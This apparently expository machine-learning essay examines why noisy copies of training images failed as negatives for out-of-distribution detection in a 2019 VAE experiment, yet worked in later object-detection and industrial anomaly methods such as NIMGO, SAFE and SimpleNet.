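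Indirect evidence comes from diffusion models, which normally receive the noise level as an extra input. Sun and colleagues removed that input from several models and measured image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better. Most models became somewhat worse, and one flow-matching model improved from 3.01 to 2.61. These results would be hard to explain if the networks could not infer the noise level from the image. One model failed badly, going from 3.99 to 40.90. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues attribute this to the way that model generates images, which magnifies small errors in the inferred noise level as the noise approaches zero. With fresh noise added at each step of generation, the same model scored 10.85, so it could still infer the noise level to some extent.

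All these networks had to estimate how much noise an image contained. An encoder that trains on noise negatives has an easier task, because it only has to distinguish images with one strong level of noise from images with none. It is therefore very unlikely that noise negatives failed on clothing and digits because the encoder could not detect the noise, so Premise 1 is almost certainly true of that experiment.

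### Noise that is hard to detect

The premise is less secure for other kinds of noise. The simplest exception is very weak noise, as the table shows. An estimator with a typical error of 0.01 cannot reliably tell a noise level of 0.005 from zero. Weaker noise can be detected in larger images, but the improvement with size is slow. If clean residuals are 0.05, noise must reach about 0.019 to raise them by three standard errors in a 784-pixel greyscale image. In a 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph, which has 192 times as many values, it must reach about 0.005.

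The data can also hide the noise. Shen (2026), in *A statistical theory for blind denoising*, asks how accurately anyone could estimate the noise level from a single noisy observation, given full knowledge of how clean data are distributed. He works with the precision 1/s² and measures the complexity of the data by a number k that, like Kadkhodaie and colleagues' intrinsic dimension, counts covering balls on a logarithmic scale. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible mean squared error in the worst case is of order

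1/d + k²/d²

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of pixels grows. The second comes from variation in clean data that resembles a change in noise level. It dominates once k exceeds about √d, or 28 for a 784-pixel image, so high dimension alone is not enough to make added noise easy to detect.

The data do not need to be low-dimensional either. Shen shows that accurate estimates are possible for data that fill the whole space, provided that their distribution is strongly log-concave, which roughly means that it has a single peak and a limited spread. The estimator takes the squared distance of the observation from the data's mean, subtracts the value expected for clean data, and divides by d. The worked example uses the same method with Gaussian residuals. The method requires a predictable amount of variation in the clean data, whether or not there is a manifold.

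That requirement is harder to meet when the data are naturally noisy. Suppose the training images are night photographs, and the camera has already added noise of 0.25. Extra noise of 0.05 raises the total only to √(0.25² + 0.05²), or 0.255. The same extra noise raised the total by 20 standard errors in the worked example, but here it raises it by 0.8. If the camera's noise also varies from one photograph to the next, as it does when the light changes, that variation hides even this small increase. Real noise can also differ between parts of an image, so some of the networks in *Image and Texture Independent Deep Learning Noise Estimation using Multiple Frames* estimate a separate level for each pixel.

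How easily noise can be detected depends as much on its spatial structure as on its strength. If noise of strength s has a correlation of ρ between neighbouring pixels, the squared difference between neighbours averages 2s²(1 − ρ). At a strength of 0.25, this is 0.125 for independent noise but only 0.0025 for noise with a correlation of 0.98, which is half of what independent clean residuals of 0.05 produce. When ρ = 1 across the whole image, the noise adds the same random value to every pixel. Its expected squared length is still 49, as for independent noise, but it changes only the brightness and leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged. In a photograph, smooth noise of this kind can look like uneven lighting. On Fashion-MNIST it would still be easy to detect, because it turns the black background grey.

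The last case adds noise to the representation instead of the pixels. Suppose a VAE's clean representations have 10 coordinates and follow a standard normal distribution, as the prior encourages. Adding noise with standard deviation s = 0.25 raises the variance of each coordinate from 1 to 1.0625. The mean square of ten clean coordinates has a standard error of √(2/10), or 0.45, so the increase is about 0.14 standard errors and the AUROC is about 0.54. The same s that was impossible to miss in pixels is nearly undetectable here because the clean representations already vary in all ten dimensions, leaving no direction in which only the noise varies.

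Simulations support this. Kadkhodaie and colleagues estimated the noise level for data with two intrinsic dimensions. The estimates were widely scattered when the surrounding space also had two dimensions, and tightly clustered when it had many more. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues trained generators on two concentric circles without giving them the noise level. The generated points were diffuse in two dimensions but clean when the circles were placed in 128 dimensions. Noise could therefore also be easy to detect in a representation with hundreds of coordinates, as it is in pixels, if the data occupied only a low-dimensional part of that representation.

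How difficult noisy inputs are as negatives depends on how strong the noise is, how it is structured and where it is added. Csiszárik and colleagues tested one kind, strong and independent noise on images with black backgrounds, which is close to the easiest case.

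## What a discriminator learns from an easy task

The encoder in the 2019 experiment could almost certainly detect the noise. According to premises 2 and 3, doing so taught it features that have nothing to do with content and do not transfer to unseen outliers. Neither premise follows from the ease of the task alone, because an easy task can have a solution that also rejects many other outliers, as the ideal discriminator does.

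### The ideal discriminator

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed fitting a density model by training it to tell data from artificial samples. They proved that the fitted parameters converge to the correct ones as the number of samples grows. They call the artificial samples noise, but the samples can come from any distribution that is easy to sample and don't have to be noisy copies of the data.

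The method works because of what an ideal discriminator computes. The formula for uniform negatives, p(x)/(p(x) + u), holds for any negatives once their density q(x) replaces u. The log odds of being an inlier are therefore log p(x) − log q(x), the log of the density ratio. For noise negatives, q is the density of noisy data. If the data follow N(0, 1) and the noise has standard deviation s, noisy data follow N(0, 1 + s²), and subtracting the two log densities gives

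½ log(1 + s²) − x²s² / (2(1 + s²))

The first term is constant, and the second lowers the ratio as x moves away from 0. With s = 0.25, the probability of being an inlier is 0.51 at x = 0, 0.33 at x = 5 and 0.05 at x = 10. With s = 1, it is 0.003 at x = 5. Both discriminators rank points by their distance from 0, as the data density does, so their AUROCs are identical for any set of outliers. The objective therefore does not guarantee that noise negatives will fail.

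In many dimensions the ranking does depend on s. Suppose images have 10 coordinates along the manifold, each with standard deviation 1, and 774 leading away from it, each with standard deviation 0.05. If a coordinate has variance v, a value u standard deviations from its mean lowers the log ratio by u²s²/(2(v + s²)). With s = 0.25, that is 0.029u² along the manifold and 0.48u² away from it. An outlier 5 standard deviations out along one manifold coordinate therefore lowers the log ratio by only about 0.7, while ordinary variation in the other 774 coordinates gives the log ratio a standard deviation of 19 across clean images. The log ratio detects such outliers with an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.67 for the data density. Stronger noise narrows this gap, because both coefficients of u² approach ½ as s grows.

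Gaussian data are a pessimistic case because their density never reaches zero. If the density of clothing images is exactly zero at a handwritten 7, the ideal discriminator rejects the 7 with certainty, however rarely a noisy shirt looks like one. So Premise 3 is false for the ideal discriminator in at least some cases. In practice, the effect of noise negatives depends on finite samples and on what networks learn from them.

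Ordinary VAE training belongs to the same family of methods. Zach (2023), in *Fully Variational Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, derived it as a way of separating real data from synthetic samples with a particular classification loss. In that loss, the term for the synthetic samples is constant whenever they cover everything the model can generate, so they have no effect on training. This fits Csiszárik and colleagues' intuition that nothing in the plain VAE objective pushes outliers away.

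### Where noisy copies never land

A discriminator can learn the ratio directly only where it has examples. In the one-dimensional case with s = 0.25, about one noisy sample in 800,000 lies more than 5 from the centre, so a training set of 60,000 would probably contain none. The problem is much worse for images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 moves a greyscale image by about 7 units in total, but only by about 0.25 in any direction chosen beforehand. To turn a shoe into a digit 7 units away, the noise would have to move it 28 standard deviations in that one direction and almost nowhere in the others.

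The discriminator's output for digits is therefore an extrapolation, which can succeed if the model has the right form. A discriminator restricted to a − bx² needs no samples at x = 5, because it can estimate b from points near the centre. With 60,000 clean and 60,000 noisy points, the standard error of b is about 0.004. The correct value of b for s = 0.25 is 0.029, seven times the standard error. For s = 0.05 it is only 0.0012, and the estimate would have the wrong sign about 38% of the time. With the wrong sign, the discriminator would rate the most distant points as the most normal.

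Research on density estimation found the same limit. *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (2018) generates its noise from the data so that the classification problem is not too easy. It includes a proof that, in the limit of very weak noise, the method is equivalent to score matching, which fits the gradient of the log density. But *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2024) shows that with a fixed number of noise samples, sampling error dominates the objective when the noise is very weak. This happened even with 10,000 samples from a one-dimensional Gaussian.

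### The density chasm

Strong noise causes a different problem, because examples that are easy to classify produce almost no gradient. With the usual logistic loss, an example on the correct side by a margin m (in log odds) contributes a gradient of size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at m = 0 and about 0.00005 at m = 10. Once a discriminator has separated speckled from clean images by a margin of 10, further training on them barely changes it. Csiszárik and colleagues used a KL loss instead, but its gradient also vanishes when the encoder's output for a noisy image exactly matches the negative prior.

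A vanishing gradient does harm when the discriminator has not yet learned the correct ratio, which Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) found is often the case. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, they show that when data and negatives differ greatly, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the ratio badly. They call this the density-chasm problem and, like Csiszárik and colleagues, blame a task that is "too easy". In their experiments, it typically appeared when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

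Their simplest example separates a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.000001 from one with standard deviation 1. The classifier has the right form and one free parameter, so neither a poor architecture nor poor optimisation can explain an error. With 10,000 samples, the best-fitting parameter was still far from the correct value. Over the range they tested, the number of samples had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is only about 13 nats, so 20 nats is not a sharp limit.

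Noise negatives for greyscale images are far beyond it. If all 784 coordinates of the clean images have independent residuals with standard deviation 0.05, as in the earlier worked example, adding noise with standard deviation 0.25 gives a KL divergence of about 900 nats. The divergence falls to 20 nats when the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03.

However, a badly estimated ratio does not always make a bad detector. In Rhodes and colleagues' one-parameter example, every value of the parameter ranks the points in the same order, so a bad estimate would not lower the AUROC. The ranking can go wrong when a model has many parameters and estimates some of them much worse than others. The density chasm is a measured failure of ratio estimation, and applying it to OOD detection is an analogy.

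Other work supports the idea that the difficulty lies partly in the shape of the loss. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) plots the logistic loss for telling two ten-dimensional Gaussians apart. As one Gaussian widens, the loss flattens around its minimum, so a wide range of wrong estimates gives almost the same loss as the right one. Lee et al. (2022), in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE*, proved that even when Gaussian noise matches the mean and covariance of the data, it can make the curvature of the loss exponentially more uneven as the dimension grows, which slows gradient descent.

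### Crossing the chasm in stages

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to replace one easy task with several harder ones. They construct a chain of intermediate datasets between the data and the noise and train a classifier on each neighbouring pair. The ratios multiply together, so with two intermediate densities p₁ and p₂,

p/q = (p/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × (p₂/q)

In the one-parameter example, this method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000.

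They also used it to model MNIST's handwritten digits with three kinds of noise: a Gaussian fitted to the digits, a more flexible Gaussian copula, and a normalising flow, which is a neural density model. The table gives a conservative estimate of the bits per pixel needed to encode the digits, and lower is better.

| Noise distribution | Noise model alone | One classifier | Staged classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
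| Gaussian | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.35 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Normalising flow | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

With Gaussian noise, a single classifier learned almost nothing about digits beyond what the noise model already contained. It gave a good result only when the noise came from the flow, whose samples resemble the data most closely. Both results agree with premise 4. The staged classifiers, however, learned a great deal from Gaussian noise. Their intermediate images were noisy digits, made by taking a weighted mixture of a digit and a Gaussian sample, and the resulting model generated recognisable digits. A network can therefore learn about content from noisy copies if it has to compare neighbouring noise levels rather than clean images with very noisy ones.

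Another of their experiments measured the effect on representations. Each example was a pair of grids of handwritten characters. In a matching pair, each character in the second grid was the letter after its counterpart in the first. The negatives were mismatched pairs. In a large mismatched pair, nearly every position is wrong, so a network can spot the mismatch without reading all the characters. As the grids grew from four characters to nine, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the characters from the representation fell by 20–60% for methods with a single ratio. For the staged method, which changed one character at a time, accuracy fell by only about 3% and stayed above 97%. This is good evidence that an easy task can leave content out of a representation, though the experiment didn't test outlier detection.

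*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) proposes a single classifier with several classes as an alternative to a chain of separate comparisons. Another alternative, *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024), trains a classifier to predict how much noise an image contains, from none to pure Gaussian noise, and derives a denoiser from its output. This works because the density of pure noise is known, so the density ratios from the classifier also give the density of noisy images. The gradient of that density shows which way to move an image to make it cleaner. A network needs to have learned something about shoes to restore a noisy image of a shoe well, so premise 2 fails for an ideal classifier of noise levels.

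*Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains diffusion models using a discriminator that estimates the ratio between the densities of desired samples and the model's own samples. The discriminator receives the noise level as an input and always compares samples with the same level, so it can't use the amount of noise to tell the two groups apart and has to find another difference.

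### Shortcuts

Even with plenty of data, a network may solve a task with the simplest feature that works and ignore the rest. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* with images made of two parts. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either part was enough to identify the class almost perfectly, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

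Four standard convolutional networks trained on the combined images scored 100%, and all of them used only the digits. When Shah and colleagues randomly swapped the photographs between test images, performance hardly changed, but when they swapped the digits, it fell to chance. A picture of a 0 above a truck would therefore get a confident answer, even though its two parts indicate different classes. Shah and colleagues point out that methods that use a network's output scores to detect unfamiliar data may fail for this reason.

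Shah and colleagues also studied synthetic data in which they could measure a feature's simplicity exactly, by the number of linear pieces its decision boundary needs. One simple feature was enough to make networks ignore 249 complex ones. In another test, the networks relied on a simple feature that allowed only 95% accuracy, and so made 5% errors, even though the complex features allowed 100%. Neither ensembles nor adversarial training removed the bias. For a network with one hidden layer and a stylised dataset, they proved that gradient descent gives the simple feature nearly all the weight. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined the bias more generally and showed that networks with one hidden layer have it.

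Noise negatives differ from Shah and colleagues' images in a way that makes premise 2 more plausible. In those images, the complex feature also identified the class. With noise negatives, the kind of garment gives no information about whether an image is a negative, because a noisy shoe and a clean shoe show the same shoe. An encoder can therefore ignore the garment even without a bias towards simplicity. Knowing what clothes look like helps only when the noise is faint enough that the encoder must work out what the clean image would look like, and noise of 0.25 is much too strong for that.

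The VAE's encoder still learns about clothing from the reconstruction term, but training with noise negatives doesn't require it to use that information to separate the images it maps to the negative prior from the rest.

Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Data Augmentation*, compared noise with other negatives more directly. They trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and gave the discriminator altered photographs as additional fakes. One alteration was Gaussian noise. Another, called jigsaw, cut a photograph into four patches and shuffled them, which keeps local texture but breaks up the object. The generated images had an FID (lower is better) of 18.64 without additional negatives, 18.72 with noise and 12.61 with jigsaw images. The discriminator evidently learned nothing from the noise negatives that improved the generator.

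With jigsaw negatives, Sinha and colleagues also used the discriminator's output to detect outliers. The average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.63 over five datasets and from 0.56 to 0.63 over 19 kinds of image corruption. Against a set of scenes it rose from 0.35 to 0.58, but against house numbers it fell from 0.75 to 0.61. They did not report the same test for noise negatives, so their results support premise 3 only indirectly. Jigsaw negatives may also offer a shortcut, since the discriminator could look for the seams between patches.

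### How hard negatives should be

A discriminator that learns little from easy negatives might learn more from harder ones. Much of the evidence comes from contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give two altered versions of an image similar representations and to give other images, called negatives, different ones. The negatives are usually drawn at random. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) gave more weight to negatives whose representations were close to the image's. The weight is proportional to exp(β × similarity), so a larger β puts more emphasis on the hardest negatives. They also corrected, approximately, for negatives from the same class as the image.

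Robinson and colleagues measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify classes from the representations. Hard negatives raised accuracy over random ones by 7.3 percentage points on STL10, a collection of object photographs, by 3 points on CIFAR-100 and by 3.6 points on Tiny ImageNet. The gain on CIFAR-10 was slight and disappeared when each image had many negatives. Hard negatives also made training much faster, and on STL10, 60 epochs with them matched 400 with random ones. Robinson and colleagues tentatively attribute the speedup in part to larger gradients.

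Increasing β further did not always help, because the negatives most similar to a picture of a dog are often other dogs, and pushing those away damages the representation. When Robinson and colleagues used class labels to correct for such cases, accuracy kept rising with β until it levelled off. Negatives that are not really outliers can also harm GANs. When Sinha and colleagues used mirrored photographs, which are still ordinary photographs, as negatives, FID rose from 18.64 to 124.32.

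Contrastive learning only loosely resembles OOD detection, because its negatives are inliers and its aim is to tell classes apart. An encoder can do that well without learning where the data distribution ends, so Robinson and colleagues' results make premise 4 more plausible but do not test it.

In *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) calculated which noise gives the most accurate parameter estimate in noise-contrastive estimation for a fixed total number of samples. They found that the best noise has a different distribution from the data, although many researchers assume the two should match because the task is then hardest. For estimating the variance of a one-dimensional Gaussian, the best Gaussian noise has 3.84 times the data's variance. Noisy copies would have that variance if s were 1.69 times the data's standard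 deviation. The best negatives in this case are easier than the hardest ones available but still far from trivial, since the ideal discriminator would classify 66% of samples correctly, compared with 51% for s = 0.25.

If the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, the best distribution puts most samples where the data are common and where their density changes most with the parameter. This result holds in the limit where nearly all samples are noise. When the parameter is the variance, the best distribution avoids points exactly one standard deviation from the mean, because a small change in the variance doesn't change the density there. All of Chehab and colleagues' examples have one or two dimensions. A follow-up, *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), concludes that the best noise may be hard to sample and that its advantage over noise resembling the data can be modest.

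Noise-contrastive estimation uses a known noise density, so it can multiply the ratio by that density to recover the data density. It therefore works tolerably well even when the negatives come from the data distribution. With equal numbers of data samples and negatives, its squared error is then twice the theoretical minimum. A detector that uses only the discriminator's output has no such correction, so the earlier objection about a perfect generator applies in full. With negatives from the data distribution, the ideal output would be 0.5 for every input.

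## When noise negatives work: frozen encoders and tuned noise strength

The best evidence against premise 3 comes from object detection. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a photograph and assigns the box a class, such as "car" or "dog". It can assign only the classes it was trained on, so it may label a zebra a horse. OOD detection here means deciding, for each box, whether the object belongs to one of those classes. Wilson, Dayoub and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Inliers Make Great Outliers*, trained a small network to do this, with noisy copies of the training images as its only negatives. They hypothesized that negatives need only be slightly altered inliers.

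### How the method works

The method, called NIMGO, takes a finished object detector (a Faster-RCNN) and leaves its weights unchanged. It uses the detector's backbone, a convolutional network that turns a photograph into feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned filter responds at each position. The backbone is therefore a frozen encoder. Training has four steps:

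1. The detector processes a clean training image and predicts boxes.
2. For each box, NIMGO crops the matching region from the feature maps of 64 convolutional layers and reduces each crop to a single number. Together these numbers form a vector of length 28,879 that represents the object.
3. NIMGO adds noise to the image, either everywhere or only inside the boxes, and runs the noisy image through the same backbone. It reuses the boxes from the clean image, so each object gets one clean vector and one noisy vector.
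4. A network with three fully connected layers learns to tell clean vectors from noisy ones.

The discriminator is a small network, and training it never changes the encoder. At test time, it receives the vector of each detected object, without added noise, and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

### Results on photographs

Wilson and colleagues used two in-distribution datasets. PASCAL-VOC (VOC) has twenty everyday classes, such as people, cats, cars and sofas, and BDD100K consists of driving scenes. The outliers came from MS-COCO and OpenImages, two general collections of photographs. In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) had selected subsets of both that were meant to contain none of the known classes.

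The table gives AUROC and FPR95 for NIMGO and for the energy score, a baseline that uses the detector's class outputs and no negatives.

| Inliers | Outliers | Energy score | NIMGO, noise in boxes | NIMGO, noise everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | OpenImages | 0.830 / 59% | 0.882 / 31% | 0.880 / 28% |
| VOC | MS-COCO | 0.837 / 57% | 0.829 / 47% | 0.779 / 51% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 0.796 / 55% | 0.875 / 40% | 0.909 / 23% |
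| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 0.775 / 60% | 0.810 / 58% | 0.824 / 45% |

On outliers from OpenImages, noise negatives roughly halved the share that the detector accepted. The better version of NIMGO also beat every earlier method compared on OpenImages, including several that retrain the whole object detector. The discriminator was trained without any unfamiliar objects, so these results show that what a network learns from noise can transfer to unseen outliers. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim.

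The results against MS-COCO are weaker. With VOC as inliers, NIMGO had a lower AUROC than the energy score, although it accepted fewer outliers at the 95% threshold. Du and colleagues' method, virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), creates negatives from the detector's features and retrains the detector with them. It had an AUROC of 0.887 on the same two datasets.

The benchmark has flaws. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found people and dining tables, both VOC classes, in the outlier sets, so a method scores lower for correctly accepting a person there. They also found that the detector trained on BDD100K made no predictions on 59% of the OpenImages outlier photographs. Those photographs don't affect AUROC or FPR95, so the scores cover only the unfamiliar objects that the detector mistook for known ones. Both problems apply to every method in the comparison, so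 they don't explain why noise did well, but they make small differences hard to interpret.

### Noise compared with other alterations

Wilson and colleagues also trained the discriminator on other altered images, with VOC as inliers. The table gives AUROCs.

| Alteration | MS-COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes painted black | 0.437 | 0.442 |
| Object pasted into another scene | 0.525 | 0.493 |
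| Boxes painted white | 0.549 | 0.570 |
| Pixels shuffled across the image | 0.679 | 0.762 |
| Object swapped with another part of the image | 0.742 | 0.786 |
| Pixels shuffled within boxes | 0.745 | 0.852 |
| Noise (range over four versions) | 0.773–0.829 | 0.872–0.884 |

Solid colours are about the easiest negatives to reject, and the discriminator learned almost nothing useful from them. This result and the weak results for shuffled pixels both fit the 2019 argument. Wilson and colleagues suggest that shuffling destroys low-level features that real outliers would still have.

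Two of the other results do not fit so well. Pasting a training object into a different training scene gives a clean, realistic image, arguably the closest to the data manifold of all the alterations, but it scored near chance, probably because the object does not change. The discriminator is trained on nearly the same dog as both an inlier and a negative, as it would be with a perfect generator. Swapping the object with another part of the image avoids this problem, because the box then contains real image content that is usually not a known object. It still scored below noise, so being realistic was not enough to make a negative better than a noisy copy.

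The differences between the better alterations are uncertain. On MS-COCO, uniform noise did better inside the boxes than across the whole image (0.829 against 0.779), while Gaussian noise did better across the whole image (0.822 against 0.773). There is no obvious reason for this reversal, and Wilson and colleagues report no variation between runs. If a difference of 0.05 could arise by chance, noise may not be better than shuffling pixels within the boxes.

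### SAFE: adversarial perturbations instead of noise

In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2023), the same group with one new co-author, then changed both the features and the negatives. *SAFE* uses only four layers of the backbone, chosen for two properties. Each has a residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output and so tends to preserve differences between inputs. Each also feeds into batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the mean and variance of the training data. Unfamiliar data can have a different mean and variance, which may make the rescaled activations abnormally large.

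The negatives in SAFE are adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

where J is the object detector's loss on the image x. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. The perturbation has no more effect on any single pixel than weak noise, but it targets what the detector relies on.

The supplement to *SAFE* compares the two kinds of negative using the same four layers. The nearest-neighbour score in the table of AUROCs below uses no negatives. It flags objects whose features lie far from those of the training objects.

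| Inliers | Outliers | Nearest neighbour | SAFE, noise | SAFE, adversarial | VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | OpenImages | 0.851 | 0.902 | 0.923 | 0.852 |
| VOC | MS-COCO | 0.861 | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.887 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 0.884 | 0.941 | 0.946 | 0.885 |
| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.890 | 0.869 |

Adversarial negatives did better on all four pairs, but never by more than about 0.02. On VOC against MS-COCO, the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. Both versions also did worse on that pair than the nearest-neighbour score, which uses a detector's features and no negatives.

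The choice of layers mattered much more. With adversarial negatives and VOC against OpenImages, the four chosen layers gave an AUROC of 0.923. The other 60 layers together gave 0.899, and random sets of four of those 60 averaged 0.688. The features a discriminator receives evidently have a large effect on what it learns from a perturbation.

### An untested explanation for the gap between outlier sets

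With VOC as inliers, MS-COCO was slightly easier than OpenImages for the energy score, the nearest-neighbour score and VOS. For SAFE, OpenImages was easier by 0.10 with noise and 0.12 with adversarial negatives. Wilson and colleagues also applied the adversarial version to a transformer-based object detector, where the gap grew to 0.18 (0.967 against 0.789).

One possible explanation is that the discriminator reacts partly to fine detail, as premise 2 would predict. Collections of photographs can differ in resolution, sharpness and compression as well as in content, and a network trained to notice small pixel changes could pick up these differences in image quality. It would then detect that a photograph came from another collection without detecting that the object was unfamiliar. A simple test would be to give it photographs of cars and dogs from OpenImages, which it should accept if it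 responds to content. Neither paper reports this test.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that a discriminator trained to reject noise may flag familiar objects as out-of-distribution in the noisy images that robot cameras often produce. This could be a serious problem for a car that drives at night, but they did not measure how often it happens.

### How strong the noise should be

Wilson and colleagues varied the noise strength α in NIMGO for VOC against OpenImages. Detection improved as α rose to a moderate level, then declined. They attribute the poor results at low α to a lack of features that distinguish the two groups, and those at high α to the noise obscuring the image.

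Comparing Wilson and colleagues' noise strengths with those in the 2019 experiment requires a common scale. Csiszárik and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 1 in 2019. Wilson and colleagues do not state their scale, but it is almost certainly 0 to 255, because their software (Detectron2) normally uses that range and noise with a standard deviation of 20 would completely obscure an image with values from 0 to 1. Their Gaussian noise has standard deviation α, and their uniform noise runs from −α/2 to α/2, which gives a standard deviation of α/√12. Dividing these standard deviations by 255 converts them to the 2019 scale.

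| Experiment | Original setting | Standard deviation, 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, 2019, Gaussian noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| NIMGO, best Gaussian noise | α = 20–30 | 0.08–0.12 |
| NIMGO, best uniform noise | α = 50–60 | 0.06–0.07 |
| NIMGO, uniform noise for BDD100K | α = 100 | 0.11 |
| SAFE, best uniform noise | α = 25–35 | 0.03–0.04 or 0.06–0.08 |
| SAFE, best adversarial perturbation | ε = 4–8 | 0.02–0.03 |

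A misprint in the formula in SAFE's supplement leaves the width of the noise distribution unclear, so SAFE has two possible noise values. If the noise runs from −α to α, the best range nearly matches NIMGO's. The adversarial perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount, so its figure is the size of that change.

The 2019 noise was thus two to three times as strong as the best Gaussian noise in NIMGO, and about four times as strong as the best uniform noise. Even noise at the best settings is probably easy to detect. In the earlier worked example, noise of 0.05 made noisy images perfectly separable from clean ones, even with only 784 pixels. But NIMGO's discriminator uses pooled features instead of pixels, and Wilson and colleagues do not report how accurately it separated the two groups. If it did so almost perfectly, premise 1 holds for NIMGO and premise 3 fails.

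They instead believe that the similarity between noisy and clean objects forces the discriminator to learn a tight boundary around the inliers. Csiszárik and colleagues also wanted negatives close to the data, but the two groups disagree about whether noisy copies are close.

The published results may slightly overstate NIMGO's performance, because the sweep used OpenImages, one of the two test sets, as its outliers. Someone who does not know what outliers to expect cannot tune α this way. However, the method is fairly insensitive to the choice of α. In the sweep, FPR95 rose to 51%, the same as VOS, only when α reached 150 to 200. The SAFE supplement also reports that a single range of α worked well for both in-distribution datasets and both sets of outliers.

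### Noise added to features

Noise can also be added to the encoder's representation of a clean image. *SimpleNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to find manufacturing defects, such as scratches and missing parts, after training only on pictures of intact products.

SimpleNet passes each picture through a frozen network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which produces a vector of 1,536 features for every position in the picture. A single trainable linear layer, the adaptor, transforms each vector. SimpleNet then makes negatives by adding independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the transformed vectors. A two-layer discriminator learns to separate the clean vectors from the noisy ones. At test time, the most anomalous position determines the picture's score.

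On MVTec AD, a benchmark with fifteen kinds of textures and objects, SimpleNet reached an average AUROC of 0.996. The best previous method, which compares features with a stored set of normal ones and uses no negatives, scored 0.991 with the same backbone. The frozen features therefore accounted for most of the performance, but noise negatives removed more than half of the remaining error.

As in the pixel experiments, an intermediate noise strength worked best. Here it was a standard deviation of 0.015, which moves a vector by about 0.015 × √1536, or 0.59. According to Liu and colleagues, stronger noise leaves a loose boundary, so defects pass as normal. Very weak noise makes training unstable, and the discriminator then fails to recognise new normal features. The 0.015 can't be compared with the pixel strengths above because features have their own scale.

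Another of their tests bears on whether the encoder should be frozen. The AUROC was 0.992 without the adaptor, 0.996 with the linear adaptor and 0.983 with a more flexible nonlinear one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the adaptor makes noisy features easier to separate from clean ones, and that a complex adaptor may overfit. Some freedom to adapt to the noise helped, but the nonlinear adaptor fell short of a perfect AUROC by about four times as much as the linear one. The differences are small in absolute terms, however, and the backbone stayed frozen in all three cases.

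Liu and colleagues also trained SimpleNet on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, with the other nine as outliers. Its average AUROC was 0.865, tied for the best in their table. Noise on features can therefore help detect unfamiliar kinds of object as well as scratches. But the backbone had already learned from ImageNet to distinguish many kinds of animals and vehicles, so SimpleNet did not have to learn those differences from the noise.

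Du and colleagues got worse results when they added Gaussian noise to features while training the object detector itself. On VOC against MS-COCO, this gave an AUROC of only 0.680, compared with 0.837 for the energy score on a detector trained without negatives. Letting the network adjust the noise to push negatives away from the inliers gave 0.667. Negatives made of pure Gaussian noise, unrelated to any real object, scored 0.860. Du and colleagues describe noise negatives as "relatively simple", but simplicity can't fully explain the low scores, because pure noise scored higher and should be easier to reject than noisy copies of real features. The noisy copies may have been so close to the inliers that the detector learned to reject some ordinary objects.

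*SimpleNet* has drawn similar criticism. *Progressive Boundary Guided Anomaly Synthesis for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2024) warns that noise without a preferred direction may leave a negative inside the normal region. It adds that this becomes more likely as normal features concentrate during training. That claim is doubtful, since noise of a fixed strength should move a feature further out of a tight cluster than out of a loose one.

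Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Anomaly Synthesis Strategy with Gradient Ascent for Industrial Anomaly Detection*, consider undirected noise ineffective for training. After adding noise, they move each negative in the direction that most increases the discriminator's loss, which makes it harder to reject. They then limit its distance from the original feature to between a minimum and, typically, twice that minimum. The method reached 0.999 on MVTec AD, but it also trains on images with foreign textures pasted in, so the gain over SimpleNet may not come from the improved noise.

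In *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation*, Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues (2025) object that SimpleNet uses the same noise distribution for every example. They report that even noise adapted to each example is ineffective on deep features when the task is to recognise images from another class. They instead multiply each feature vector by a matrix close to the identity, which a second network produces for that example. Each coordinate of the result can depend on every coordinate of the original vector, so the change can follow relationships between features, unlike independent noise.

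### Why noise failed in 2019 and worked later

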